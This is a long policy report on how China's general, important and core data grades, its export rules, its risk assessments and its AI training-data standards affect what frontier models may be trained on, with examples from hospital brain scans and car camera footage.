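# National data classification and the training of frontier AI models

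## Data grades and what it takes for one to limit training

A national data classification scheme sorts data by the harm that its leak, alteration or misuse could do to the country, and sets duties for each level on storage, security, reporting and, above all, export. China has the most developed scheme. Its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, distinguishes general, important and core data. Other states pursue some of the same goals through secrecy laws and requirements to keep certain data in the country.

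Because AI models learn from data, a data classification scheme could in principle limit what the most capable models learn and, through that, who may use them. Existing grades mostly govern where data may go and who may hold it, and they seldom forbid training. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control*, a report on Chinese health data, describes a system that allows large-scale use at home and restricts pooling across borders. Beijing's free trade zone has a threshold specifically for AI training businesses, but it applies to exports. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), such a business now needs a security assessment once its exports cover 100,000 people, up from 10,000. Training on the same records inside China does not trigger the assessment. China's 2024 regulation on network data also applies to AI companies' data processing, though, as *An Evaluation Framework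 for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, it does not classify or approve models.

### How developers make and provide a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. All the text, code, images and other records it learns from make up its training corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says developers begin by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet and cleaning them. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and sometimes private details or dangerous knowledge.

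Developers then pre-train the model by running billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple computing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts those strengths, which are called the model's weights. Training produces only the weights, so the model would work as before even if the developer deleted the whole corpus afterwards. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images, to make it good at a particular job. The corpus includes the data for both stages.

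Data can also reach a model by other routes. Developers connect finished models to external databases, so that a model can read a record during use without having trained on it. A ban on training would leave that route open. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and they don't need access to the teacher's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

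The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules lists programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways a company can put a model on the market. This report groups them into three.

- With interface access, users send requests over a network and get answers back, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.
- With a hosted copy, a cloud company or a large customer runs the weights in its own data centre under a contract.
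- With published weights, anyone can download the model, run it offline and fine-tune it further.

A state could limit a model to cleared users by checking who logs in if they use it through an interface, or by setting contract terms if they use a hosted copy. Neither control works once the weights are public. Developers cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

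### What a data grade is

A data grade is a legal level that a state assigns to data according to the harm that its leak, alteration or misuse could cause. Graded data is data at any level above the lowest. Article 21 of the Chinese law, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), bases the level on how much the data matters to economic and social development and how much danger would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained or used it. TechHQ's *China’s data law* (2021) quotes examples from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which classes data on military aircraft and airports as core data, data on cargo transport at civil airports as important data, and information on ordinary flights as general data. State secrets, whose disclosure is a crime, rank above all three.

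The grade matters because of the duties that come with it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a company that holds important data must process it on systems with a fairly high official security rating and audit its data security every year. It must also get approval from two regulators before it sends the data abroad. None of these duties concerns what the company may compute with the data.

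Several other bodies of law restrict the same records for different reasons. The closest is personal-data law, which protects the individual a record describes. Under Chinese law, one patient's brain scan is sensitive personal information, and a hospital needs that patient's separate consent to use it. One scan reveals almost nothing about the nation, but 100,000 scans might, so a collection of records can have a grade that no single record in it has. The National Law Review reports that in Beijing's free trade zone, personal information on more than 10 million people counts as important data, and that 100,000 people are enough for some especially sensitive kinds. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists medical information among those kinds.

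Trade secrets protect a firm's advantage over its competitors. A battery maker, for example, can keep its electrolyte recipe secret, sell it or publish it. Holders of graded data don't have that freedom, because the interest at stake is the state's. The two categories can overlap. According to DLA Piper, the Guangxi free trade zone counts certain trade secrets of key enterprises as important data when they appear in the scripts of shopping livestreams.

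Copyright protects an author's expression, whether or not the work is public. A bestselling novel is under copyright but has no grade, so a licence from the author is enough to permit training on it. A table of seabed depths could have a high grade and little or no copyright protection. According to the European Commission, EU rules require providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties apply even if the content poses no risk to national security.

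Content censorship is the easiest of these to confuse with grading, since it too comes from the state and cites security, but its concern is the message. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a draft standard on training data translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines safety to include, in CSET's summary, the removal of content that criticises Communist Party rule. Such content is often public already, and the censor wants it out of the corpus because of what a model might then tell people. Censorship therefore targets training directly. A grade rarely does, because it typically covers accurate records that the state itself finds valuable and wants to keep in few hands.

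### Data and information

The Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", which includes paper ledgers. A grade therefore applies to a record rather than to the information in it. If a civil airport's cargo figures are important data, for example, the grade applies to the table in the airport's computers. Restricting access to that table would not stop someone from learning that freight doubled in March by counting aircraft from the perimeter road, or perhaps by reading the freight companies' annual reports closely.

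Lawyers have not settled how far the law should follow this distinction between data and information. *The Making of Data Security Law in China* (Ding, 2024) quotes a formula from the International Organisation for Standardisation in which data is the carrier and information is the content. Ding finds the formula more confusing than helpful because it also treats the two as the same. Some Chinese scholars accept the carrier and content account, others dispute it, and most countries' statutes do not separate the terms. Ding worries mainly about confusion over rights and in court rulings. But the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert, whom Ding cites, connects treating data as information with European data protection law's failure to regulate machine learning meaningfully.

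The carrier-and-content picture is good enough for machine learning. Training on records produces weights that hold much of the information but, apart from memorised passages, not the records themselves. For example, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, trained a model called Neuro-VL on nearly one million brain examinations of about 450,000 patients, which the University of Michigan's hospitals had accumulated in routine care between 1995 and 2025. The team released the code, the weights and a benchmark, but not the training archive. Anyone can now download what the model learned from those patients without access to the archive, and a rule about the custody of scans would not cover the download.

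### Five conditions

A data grade limits what a model learns only if all of the following hold:

1. The data would otherwise enter the training corpus.
2. The law forbids its use in training, or makes that use costly.
3. The developer can recognise the data as graded.
4. Someone can detect a breach.
5. Nothing else teaches the model the same thing.

A data grade limits training only if the data would otherwise have entered the corpus. Much of what a state would want to grade sits in closed systems that no web crawler reaches, and a prohibition on using it changes nothing until somebody offers it to a developer. Even where a market exists, such offers may be few. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a study of Chinese data law, finds that the country's data exchanges mostly list data products, services and packaged access rights. The raw institutional datasets that would expand what a developer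 can train on are largely absent. Institutions may be withholding data out of caution or commercial interest when an observer attributes its absence to the grade.

A data grade can limit training without prohibiting it, because developers weigh each source of data against the alternatives. A developer may drop a dataset it could lawfully use if the grade requires secure systems, annual audits and a wait for export approval. How much a developer will accept depends on the dataset's value. A frontier developer already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a system, so it can handle a lot of paperwork for data it really wants.

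Graded data is hard to recognize because the grade often depends on facts outside the record, such as how many similar records the holder has or how precise they are. Someone therefore has to mark the data at its source. The Chinese State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (Sabio, 2024) requires companies to identify and declare their important data and encourages them to use data labels. But companies have an incentive not to declare it, and DLA Piper advises them to be cautious before formally reporting such data because of the obligations that follow once a regulator agrees that it is important. If the holder never declares the data, it reaches a developer unmarked.

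Detection matters only for developers who would not respect a data grade unless they could be caught breaching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent, partly because developers protect their trade secrets. This makes breaches harder to detect.

A grade limits what a model learns only if nothing else teaches the same thing, because it restricts data rather than information. If a public dataset, a textbook or another model's outputs carry the same information, the grade still keeps particular records out of the corpus, but the model still learns what they contain. Substitutes vary in quality, though, and a poorer source may teach the information less reliably, which is enough of a limit for some purposes.

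If a state graded a hospital's imaging archive like the one in Michigan, the grade could limit training only when the hospital trained a model itself or a developer sought a deal for the scans. Web crawlers would not have found them, and Zhao and colleagues name the lack of access to private clinical data as a major limitation of general-purpose models. An export rule would stop a foreign developer but not a domestic one, security duties would add costs for both, and only a ban on training would stop the hospital's own researchers. The hospital knows what it holds, but a developer who buys scans from a middleman may not know they are graded, because a graded brain scan looks like any other and, if the grade rests on the number of patients, no single scan reveals it. Catching the developer after training would be harder still, because the weights do not store the scans as files an inspector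 could open. The inspector would need the training records or an employee willing to disclose what was used. On possible substitutes for the archive, the review *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) counted 146 brain-imaging datasets, of which 46 were free to download and 108 were available when those requiring a data agreement are included. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) calls public datasets the bedrock of the field. Yet Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points on average across 17 sets of questions, which suggests that it learned something from the archive that it had not learned from open sources. Access to an archive cannot explain the whole gap, though, because NeuroVFM, an earlier specialist model from the same researchers that had also learned from hospital scans, trailed Neuro-VL by 23.0 points and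 so did worse than GPT-5.4. And now that Neuro-VL's weights are public, another developer could train on its answers and gain part of the benefit without any scans from Michigan.

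## China's general, important and core data

The term "important data" entered Chinese law with the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, but neither that law nor the Data Security Law of 2021 defined it. China Brief's *China’s “Important Data” Regime Challenges Global Norms* suggests that this was deliberate, because ministries and local governments were meant to work out what counted in their own fields. The 2021 law added a higher grade, core data, with stricter rules. In DigiChina's translation, core data relates to national security, "the lifelines of the national economy", important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests.

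China's cabinet, the State Council, defined important data, the middle of the three grades, in *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the network data regulation that took effect in January 2025. Important data comes from a specific field, group or region, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and its leak, alteration or misuse could "directly jeopardize national security, economic operation, social stability, and public health and safety", as translated in Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* (2024). General data is everything below that grade.

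These rules give companies little help in grading their own data. The detail is in a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, in force since October 2024. It is a recommended standard, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it, and it does not apply to state secrets or military data, according to *Data security technology* (2024), a draft English translation. Its definition of important data nearly matches the regulation's. It defines core data as important data with unusually wide coverage, high precision, large scale or depth that, "once illegally used or shared, may directly affect political security", as translated in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* (Huld, 2024).

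### Whose interests suffer, and how badly

To grade a dataset under the standard, a company imagines that someone has leaked, altered or destroyed it, or has illegally obtained, used or shared it. The company then works out whose interests would suffer and how badly, and looks up the corresponding grade in a table. CISTEC, a trade-control research centre, includes the table in its partial Japanese translation, *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024).

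| Whose interests suffer | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interests | Core | Important | General |
| An organisation or individual | General | General | General |

Data is classed as at least important if it could cause any direct harm to national security, however mild. The classification therefore depends heavily on what counts as national security. The standard's long list of considerations includes food supply, ecological protection, traditional culture and the security of AI, as well as territory and military attack. Data whose leak would harm only a single company is general, even if the leak could bankrupt that company.

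According to a note under the table, harm to a large number of people or organisations may also affect the economy, social order or national security. A hospital's imaging archive could receive a grade this way. Huld adds that the most serious possible effect determines the grade, and that the company must consider what someone could do with data combined from several sources.

An annex gives examples of important data, such as unpublished soil surveys, design drawings of nuclear power stations, genetic information about ethnic groups and the trade secrets of key companies. Linklaters' *China* (2024) compares the annex with a leaked draft and finds that the final version added data that could affect the security of AI and dropped undisclosed government and intelligence data. The firm guesses that the dropped data had moved up to core data or state secrets.

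Every event in the company's thought experiment is either a security failure or an illegal act. A hospital that lawfully trains a model on its own scans causes none of these events. The scans may well be important data, but only because of what would happen if they leaked or were obtained illegally. The standard has no separate test for what a model might learn from them.

### Hong Yanqing's argument

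Chinese law already protected personal information and state secrets before it had these grades. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who drafted many of the country's data-protection standards, argued in a 2021 article that more was needed. According to China Brief's summary, he reasons that data held by a company is often worth more to the country, society and individuals than to the company, which may lose less than everyone else if the data leaks. Hong therefore wants to judge data by the interests it could affect rather than by "who controls the data". Because a company cannot see all of those interests from the inside, he thinks the state has to decide from the top down.

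Hong gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and the illegal use of personal data to influence the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election. The example isn't ideal because, as China Brief points out, American and British law already protected the personal information involved. The argument is stronger for data that doesn't identify anyone. A carmaker's records of traffic near a naval base may be worthless to the carmaker but very useful to a foreign military, and privacy law doesn't cover them.

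Hong's reasoning also explains why the scheme covers private companies. Its practical weakness is that officials cannot grade a company's data without help from the company, which knows what is in its databases, even though the state may know best which interests matter.

### From a company's inventory to a national catalogue

In the industrial sector, where the procedure is most developed, data gets its grade roughly as follows.

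1. Under the coordination of a national data security body, a ministry or local government issues rules for identifying important data in its field. The industrial guidelines cover 20 sectors, from steel to software, according to Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China’s Data Security And Important Data*.
2. The company makes an inventory of its data, sorts it by industry and business use, and picks out whatever meets the criteria. If its sector has no rules, it uses the national standard.
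3. Business, security and legal staff review the preliminary list.
4. The company files the list with its regulator as a catalogue of important data. The entries describe where the data came from, how and why the company processes it and who else receives it, but they leave out the data itself.
5. The regulator confirms that data is important by notifying the company or publishing the designation. Local offices merge the companies' catalogues and send them up to the ministry, which compiles a national one for the sector.
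6. The company updates its filing when the data changes materially.

This is less top-down than Hong's argument suggests. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) describes a gradual shift from regulators drawing up catalogues to companies identifying their own important data since the network data regulation took effect. The company now makes the first judgement, from the inside perspective that Hong thought inadequate, and it has reasons to keep the list short. A regulator can correct an entry it disagrees with but will have trouble noticing a dataset the company left out.

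### What the holder must do

A company that holds important data must keep it on secure systems and get approval to export it. It must also put a senior manager in charge of data security and set up a department to monitor risks and run emergency drills. If it holds certain kinds or quantities of important data, it must vet the backgrounds of key staff. Before it passes important data to another company or processes it jointly, it must assess whether the purpose is legitimate and necessary and whether the recipient can be trusted. If a merger or bankruptcy could put the data at risk, the company must report what will happen to the data. Under the State Council's regulation, any company with personal information on at least 10 million people has some of the same duties, including the security manager and the merger report, even if its records have not been graded.

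None of these duties forbids training. The Data Security Law lists "use" and "processing" as ways of handling data, so training presumably counts as handling too and is lawful if the company meets its obligations. The regulation's only article on generative AI requires providers to strengthen the security of their training data, which implies that providers will hold such data.

A few provisions could still stop a particular training run. When one company gives another important data or personal information, their contract must set the purpose, method and scope of processing, and the recipient must keep to those terms. A cloud provider hired only to store important data therefore can't train on it. A stricter rule applies to contractors that serve government bodies or operators of critical infrastructure. Without the client's consent, they may not use the client's data, whatever its grade,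 or even run correlation analysis on it.

The closest thing to a ban is a requirement that provincial or higher authorities intervene when a company's processing of important data might endanger national security. They must order the company to fix the problem, stop processing the data or take similar measures. Officials could use this power against a training run, but only if they found that the particular run might endanger national security.

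The fines are small for a frontier AI developer. A company that neglects its duties can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or causes a serious leak. For core data, DigiChina's translation of the 2021 law puts the fine at 2 million to 10 million yuan where a breach endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests. In serious cases, the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which would worry a large developer much more than a fine. Core data is also subject to further rules outside the network data regulation.

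### The annual risk assessment

Holders of important data already had to assess their risks every year, but the law gave little detail on how. The Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment, in force since 20 August 2026, set out the procedure. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* (2026), a company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It must send the report to its regulator within 20 working days of finishing the assessment and keep it for at least three years, during which officials can check its accuracy. If the security of the data becomes materially worse, the company must reassess the affected part without waiting for the next annual assessment. The measures encourage, but do not require, holders of general data to do an assessment at least once every three years.

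Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* lists AI-related risks that the assessment should also cover, including excessive bulk collection, data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in a training corpus) and models that memorise and leak their training data. A developer that trains on important data would have to examine and report these risks once a year. It could then continue training unless the regulator objected. Even if an assessment finds a danger to national security, the authorities first order the company to correct it. They may make the company stop processing important data only if it refuses or fails to do so.

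The government eased the rules considerably between the draft of December 2025 and the final text. The draft gave companies 10 working days to file their reports and included a compulsory template, which the final version drops. The draft also required regulators to demand a certified outside assessor in serious cases, such as after a leak of important data, but the final text lets them decide. Under the final text, an outside assessor that finds a major risk must tell its client but need not tell the regulator, as the draft would have required.

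Geopolitechs interprets the changes as a deliberate signal to business. But supervision grew stronger in one respect. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had issued the draft alone, while the industry and public security ministries also signed the final measures.

### When street video becomes important data

Cars with cameras film everything around them, and developers of self-driving systems train on the footage. China's automobile data rules of 2021 were among the first to say what important data meant in a particular industry. National Law Review's *A Brief Analysis of Several Provisions on the Security Management* lists their six categories:

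- geographic and traffic data about sensitive areas, such as military zones and government offices
- data that reflects the economy, such as vehicle flows and logistics
- operating data from the charging network
- video and images from outside the car that contain faces or licence plates
- personal information on more than 100,000 people
- any other data that could endanger national security, the public interest or legitimate private interests

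The 2021 rules set no minimum length, image quality or number of people for video that cars film of their surroundings. On a literal reading, ten minutes of video of a busy street from one car is important data if it contains a face or a licence plate. The company must then store it in China and report on its data security every year. In *行稳致远*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, criticise categories of this kind for having no numerical thresholds and no connection to actual business uses. Companies with good reasons to export fairly harmless data found it hard to do so lawfully.

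In February 2026 eight government departments published guidelines on exporting car data, with much more precise criteria. JETRO's *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, reproduces them in a table. Video from a car's cameras is important data if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The box around a face measures at least 32 pixels on its shortest side, or the box around a licence plate at least 16.
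- The raw footage adds up to at least 2,000 hours, or the original images to at least 10 million.
- The footage comes from at least 100,000 vehicles operating in China.
- It shows traffic or freight flows that reflect the economy of a prefecture-level city or larger area, over at least 30 days.
- It shows sensitive places or police operations, or someone could work them out from it.

The ten-minute clip now becomes important data when a passer-by's face reaches 32 pixels. The company can avoid this by blurring faces and plates, because the pixel limits match those at which a separate national standard requires anonymisation, as 段 and colleagues explain. However, blurring does not reduce the amount of footage. A hundred cars that each record eight hours a day with one camera produce 800 hours daily and pass 2,000 hours on the third day.

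JETRO's table has a separate row for datasets used to train self-driving systems. That row omits the pixel test but includes the limits of 2,000 hours, 10 million images and 100,000 vehicles, which also apply to material generated from the footage or images. Most datasets large enough to train a good driving system would probably qualify as important data, even though the guidelines treat them as an ordinary product of developing self-driving cars. A Chinese carmaker can train on 50,000 hours of street video in China if it handles the footage properly, but it needs approval to send the footage to a laboratory in Germany.

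Mapping law restricts training on street video more directly than the footage's grade does. Footage with precise coordinates can count as surveying data, which in principle only companies with a surveying licence may collect, store or process. An unlicensed developer may therefore be unable to train on the footage even inside China.

The 2026 thresholds have not settled which vehicle data is important, since they appear in guidelines about exports. Huld stresses in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* that they are criteria for identifying important data, not a catalogue of it. According to 段 and colleagues, carmakers filing their catalogues in China still rely mainly on the 2021 rules, a telecoms standard and an identification guide that regulators sent only to selected companies. A short clip with a recognisable face 20 pixels wide could therefore be important data under the 2021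 rules but general data under the export guidelines.

### Unpublished lists and official silence

When only some companies have received a guide, a developer without it can't check street video against its criteria before buying, even though the seller may have seen them. The published rules also vary. *Divergent approaches to the categorisation of ‘important data’ in China* (Bird, Li and Xu, 2024) describes three methods that authorities adopted within a few weeks of one another. The industry ministry required companies to file annual assessments of their important data without giving them a definition or a catalogue. A district of Shanghai listed data that companies could export freely, and Tianjin's free trade zone listed data that they could not export without further procedures.

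The criteria also vary in substance. Tianjin's list includes diagnosis and treatment records for more than 100,000 people, while the 2026 car guidelines drop the old test of personal information on 100,000 people. Some entries are open-ended. The Beijing Municipal Government's list for the car industry includes supply-chain data of "a certain scale", with no figure given, and any other data that the industry's regulators designate.

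Since March 2024, companies have had some protection from this uncertainty. A company doesn't have to declare data as important for an export security assessment unless the authorities have notified it that the data is important or have published the data as such. The network data regulation confirms that this holds even when the company has itself identified the data as important and reported it. IAPP's *China issues the Regulations on Network Data Security Management* describes the rule broadly, as permission to treat data as not important until a catalogue lists it or a regulator says it is important.

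The protection is narrower for duties inside China. According to Conventus Law, the Cyberspace Administration told companies in May 2025 that it would not penalise a company for failing to identify or specially protect important data if its sector had no rules and no regulator had told it to do so. A carmaker can't rely on that, because its sector does have rules. The hardest case is a company that files its catalogue and never gets a reply. It can export the data without treating it as important, but it is less clear whether it must carry out the annual risk assessment. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) says only that, in practice, a company's status depends "largely" on official notification.

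Chinese officials can defend the arrangement as flexible, since steelmakers and hospitals hold very different data, free trade zones can try out different lists, and regulators can revise a threshold without a new law. The law firm Ashurst considered the duty to notify companies or publish designations a positive sign for predictability, but found the rules fragmented. Critics think the arrangement allows too much discretion. Jamestown Foundation calls the 2025 definition an improvement but still vague, and China Brief doubts that Beijing can keep the category narrow when so many officials help define it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, European negotiators have made a similar complaint because carmakers struggle to send even non-personal data back to headquarters.

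Compliance has become less burdensome since 2024, and in the car industry more precisely defined, which supports the officials' position. The critics' concern about scope is also supported, because an authority can still designate new data under a catch-all clause. The notification rule protects a company from punishment for exports it made before the designation. Once notified, the company has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to keep exporting. If a developer has already trained a model on the data by then, the network data regulation has no provision for what should happen to the weights.

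## China's rules for training data

China also has rules written specifically for AI training, all newer than the Data Security Law. The first were the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other departments brought into force in August 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also try to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. The article also requires them to comply with the Data Security Law, so the duties attached to each data grade still apply, but it adds no further limits on important or core data.

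The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a hospital that trains a diagnostic model only for its own doctors. The hospital must still protect its scans as important data if they qualify, because the grades have no exemption for private use.

Two later provisions add little. Article 19 of the network data regulation imposes only a general duty to secure training data. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to support research, build up infrastructure such as training data and computing power, and strengthen safety supervision. The article places no specific duty on developers.

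Two national standards contain the detailed rules. The market regulator (SAMR) and the standards administration (SAC) issued them in final form in April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. Both are recommended rather than compulsory. GB/T 45652-2025, the training-data standard, covers pre-training and fine-tuning data. GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, and covers whole AI services, with a chapter on training data. CSET has translated the second standard as SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

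### From a website to a corpus

A developer that follows both standards builds its corpus roughly like this:

1. Before collecting anything, it takes a random sample from each source, which may be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it leaves the source alone.
2. It records where the data came from. For a website that means the address, for a bought dataset the name, supplier and contract, and for users' conversations their authorisation. It may not scrape sites that forbid scraping, and it must turn down commercial data if the seller can't document its source, quality and safety.
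3. It samples the data again after collection and drops any source that exceeds the same 5%.
4. It filters everything that remains, using keywords, classification models and human spot checks.
5. It tests the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

These figures all come from the final texts. The draft of the training-data standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), had no 5% limit in its requirements. It would have required developers to identify, record and adequately filter risky content. The 5% limit was already in TC260-003, so it was not new to the industry in 2025.

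The final standards also require each type of data, such as images or text in one language, to come from several sources, and the training-data standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. "Source" presumably means a kind of source, such as websites, suppliers or users, because a literal reading would allow no more than 100 sources per type, while a web crawl covers millions of domains. Developers that use foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of Chinese data, but neither standard gives a ratio.

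A corpus can pass these tests and still contain many bad items. It passes the human check with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, and an estimate from a sample of that size can easily be off by half a percentage point. A corpus of a billion documents would still pass the 98% test if software flagged 20 million of them.

The rules for personal information are much stricter. Under the service standard's assessment method, an assessor samples at least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, and the corpus fails the test if even one of them contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. Consent for sensitive information must be separate.

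### Unwanted content and protected records

The 5% limit applies to 29 types of content that the service standard lists in an appendix. Eight violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, pornography, false information and harm to the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy.

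The rules are meant to control what a model tells the public, as the standard's tests of finished models show. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of those it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Regulators want models to discuss these subjects in an approved way, whereas they want few people to have access to graded data.

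This difference explains why a percentage limit can work for one purpose and not the other. A few thousand subversive pamphlets in a very large corpus may have little effect on a model's output about politics, particularly after further training. But a single set of nuclear reactor design drawings may be too much, however small its share of the corpus.

An unpublished soil survey can count as important data and still pass the content checks, because a table of soil acidity is accurate, politically harmless and free of personal information. A keyword filter is unlikely to remove it. The service standard recommends at least 10,000 keywords, but its minimums for individual risks cover only political content and discrimination.

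China's consent rules and data classification rules apply to patient records independently. If a hospital gets separate consent from each of 200,000 patients to train a model on their scans, it has met the consent requirement, but the collection may still be important data. If the hospital had scans from only 50 patients and no consent, the scans would probably be general data, but it still could not use them without some other legal basis.

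The two sets of rules overlap on trade secrets. The grading standard counts key companies' trade secrets as important data, and the service standard lists disclosure of other people's trade secrets as unwanted content. If a battery maker's recipe leaked onto a web forum, a developer that recognised it would have to remove it from its training data. However, the reason would be the harm to the battery maker, which could still train its own model on the recipe.

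The 29 types also include "endangering national security", which an official could stretch to cover a leaked map of military fuel depots. But it appears in a list of propaganda and incitement, so it seems to have been written for content that attacks the state rather than records that an enemy could use.

### Whether any clause bars important or core data

No clause in the Interim Measures, Article 19, the Cybersecurity Law's AI article or the two standards' own requirements bars important or core data by name from a training corpus. The standards' requirements mention neither grade.

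The training-data standard requires developers to include rules for classifying and grading data in their security policy. The tools that prepare the data must be as secure as its grade requires. An assessor looks up the grade the developer has assigned and checks the tools against the developer's own rules for that grade. These requirements assume that developers will process data of various grades. The draft had a blunter requirement to manage all training data by category and grade, but this was not a ban either.

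Other rules could still restrict what developers train on. Developers that use an industry's data must follow that industry's rules, so if a ministry banned training on certain records, a developer that ignored the ban would also fail to meet the training-data standard. The licensing rule for precise map data already works somewhat like this. The standard also incorporates chapter 5 of *Information security technology* (2022), the national standard on processing network data, so any limit in that chapter applies to training.

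The committee responsible for both AI standards addresses important data more explicitly in voluntary guidance. SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) asks developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. For training data that contains important data, it asks only that they comply with data security rules. The committee thus considered some knowledge too dangerous for a model to learn, but defined that knowledge by subject, not by whether it counts as important data. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, also advises companies to be able to explain whether their training data includes important data, which suggests that including it is not always prohibited.

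The record-keeping rules could give an inspector limited help in finding important data. Each item in the corpus must carry details of its source, and developers must keep training batches separate and labelled so that they can trace the content. The required details include the web address or the supplier's name, but not the data's grade. An inspector who knew that a supplier's archive was important data could look for that supplier in the records. Without that knowledge, the inspector could not use the records to distinguish the archive from other purchases.

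### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The standards are only recommended, but a company that wants to launch a public chatbot can't easily ignore the thresholds. Under the Interim Measures, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an official filing, and the service standard supports this process, according to its introduction. The system is still in routine use. The business news outlet Yicai reported in November 2026 that Shanghai had registered five more generative AI services.

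It is much less clear how closely officials check a corpus. In its introduction to the translated service standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models. The consent test seems especially hard to meet, because a random sample of 4,000 web pages will contain many names and a developer would have to show a legal basis for using each one.

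In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included developers that trained models on infringing material, false content scraped from the web or data from unlawful sources. In June the agency reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. That total covers every kind of violation, including services that had never filed, so it does not show how often training data was the problem. The campaign's stated targets did not include training on important data.

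### The draft opinions of November 2026

While regulators were tightening the rules on content, other parts of the government were trying to get developers more data. *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (Lin, 2025) describes China's training data as scarce, scattered and often poor, and names regulation as one of the causes. A government plan to build more industrial datasets treats data as a growing bottleneck, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. CSET translated the draft as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), and the final version came out on 8 June 2026. Two days later, MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reported that the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of developing China's data economy, would refine the rules on using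 data for AI.

The agency published draft opinions, *关于完善数据规则 赋能人工智能创新发展的若干意见* (2026), on 26 November 2026, with comments due by 6 December. Xinhua, the state news agency, counts twelve measures in three areas: the use of data in training and inference, the rights of the parties involved, and liability and security.

The draft starts from property rights in data, which Chinese policy divides into the rights to hold it, use it and trade in it. Under the draft, a company with the right to use data could train on it, and a company with the right to trade in it could supply it to others for training. In both cases, the company would have to comply with the law and contracts and respect other people's rights. Companies could also train on data that they lawfully collect in the course of business. A factory could retrieve the data that its smart machines send to a service provider and share it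 with an AI developer, but the provider would need the factory's explicit authorisation to share it with a developer.

The biggest change may be that, if a contract doesn't specify how the buyer can use the data, the buyer could train on it or pass it to others for training, unless this broke the law or infringed someone's rights. This would remove uncertainty for general data. It would help much less with important data, because a contract that transfers important data without stating the purpose of processing is already defective.

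Another measure would let companies train on "derived data", which is data they have made more valuable by changing it substantially through analysis or expert work. Changing the data this way could free a developer from some of the original supplier's claims, but it would not necessarily remove the data's grade. Under the 2026 guidelines for car data, for example, material generated from street video can still count as important data when a company exports it.

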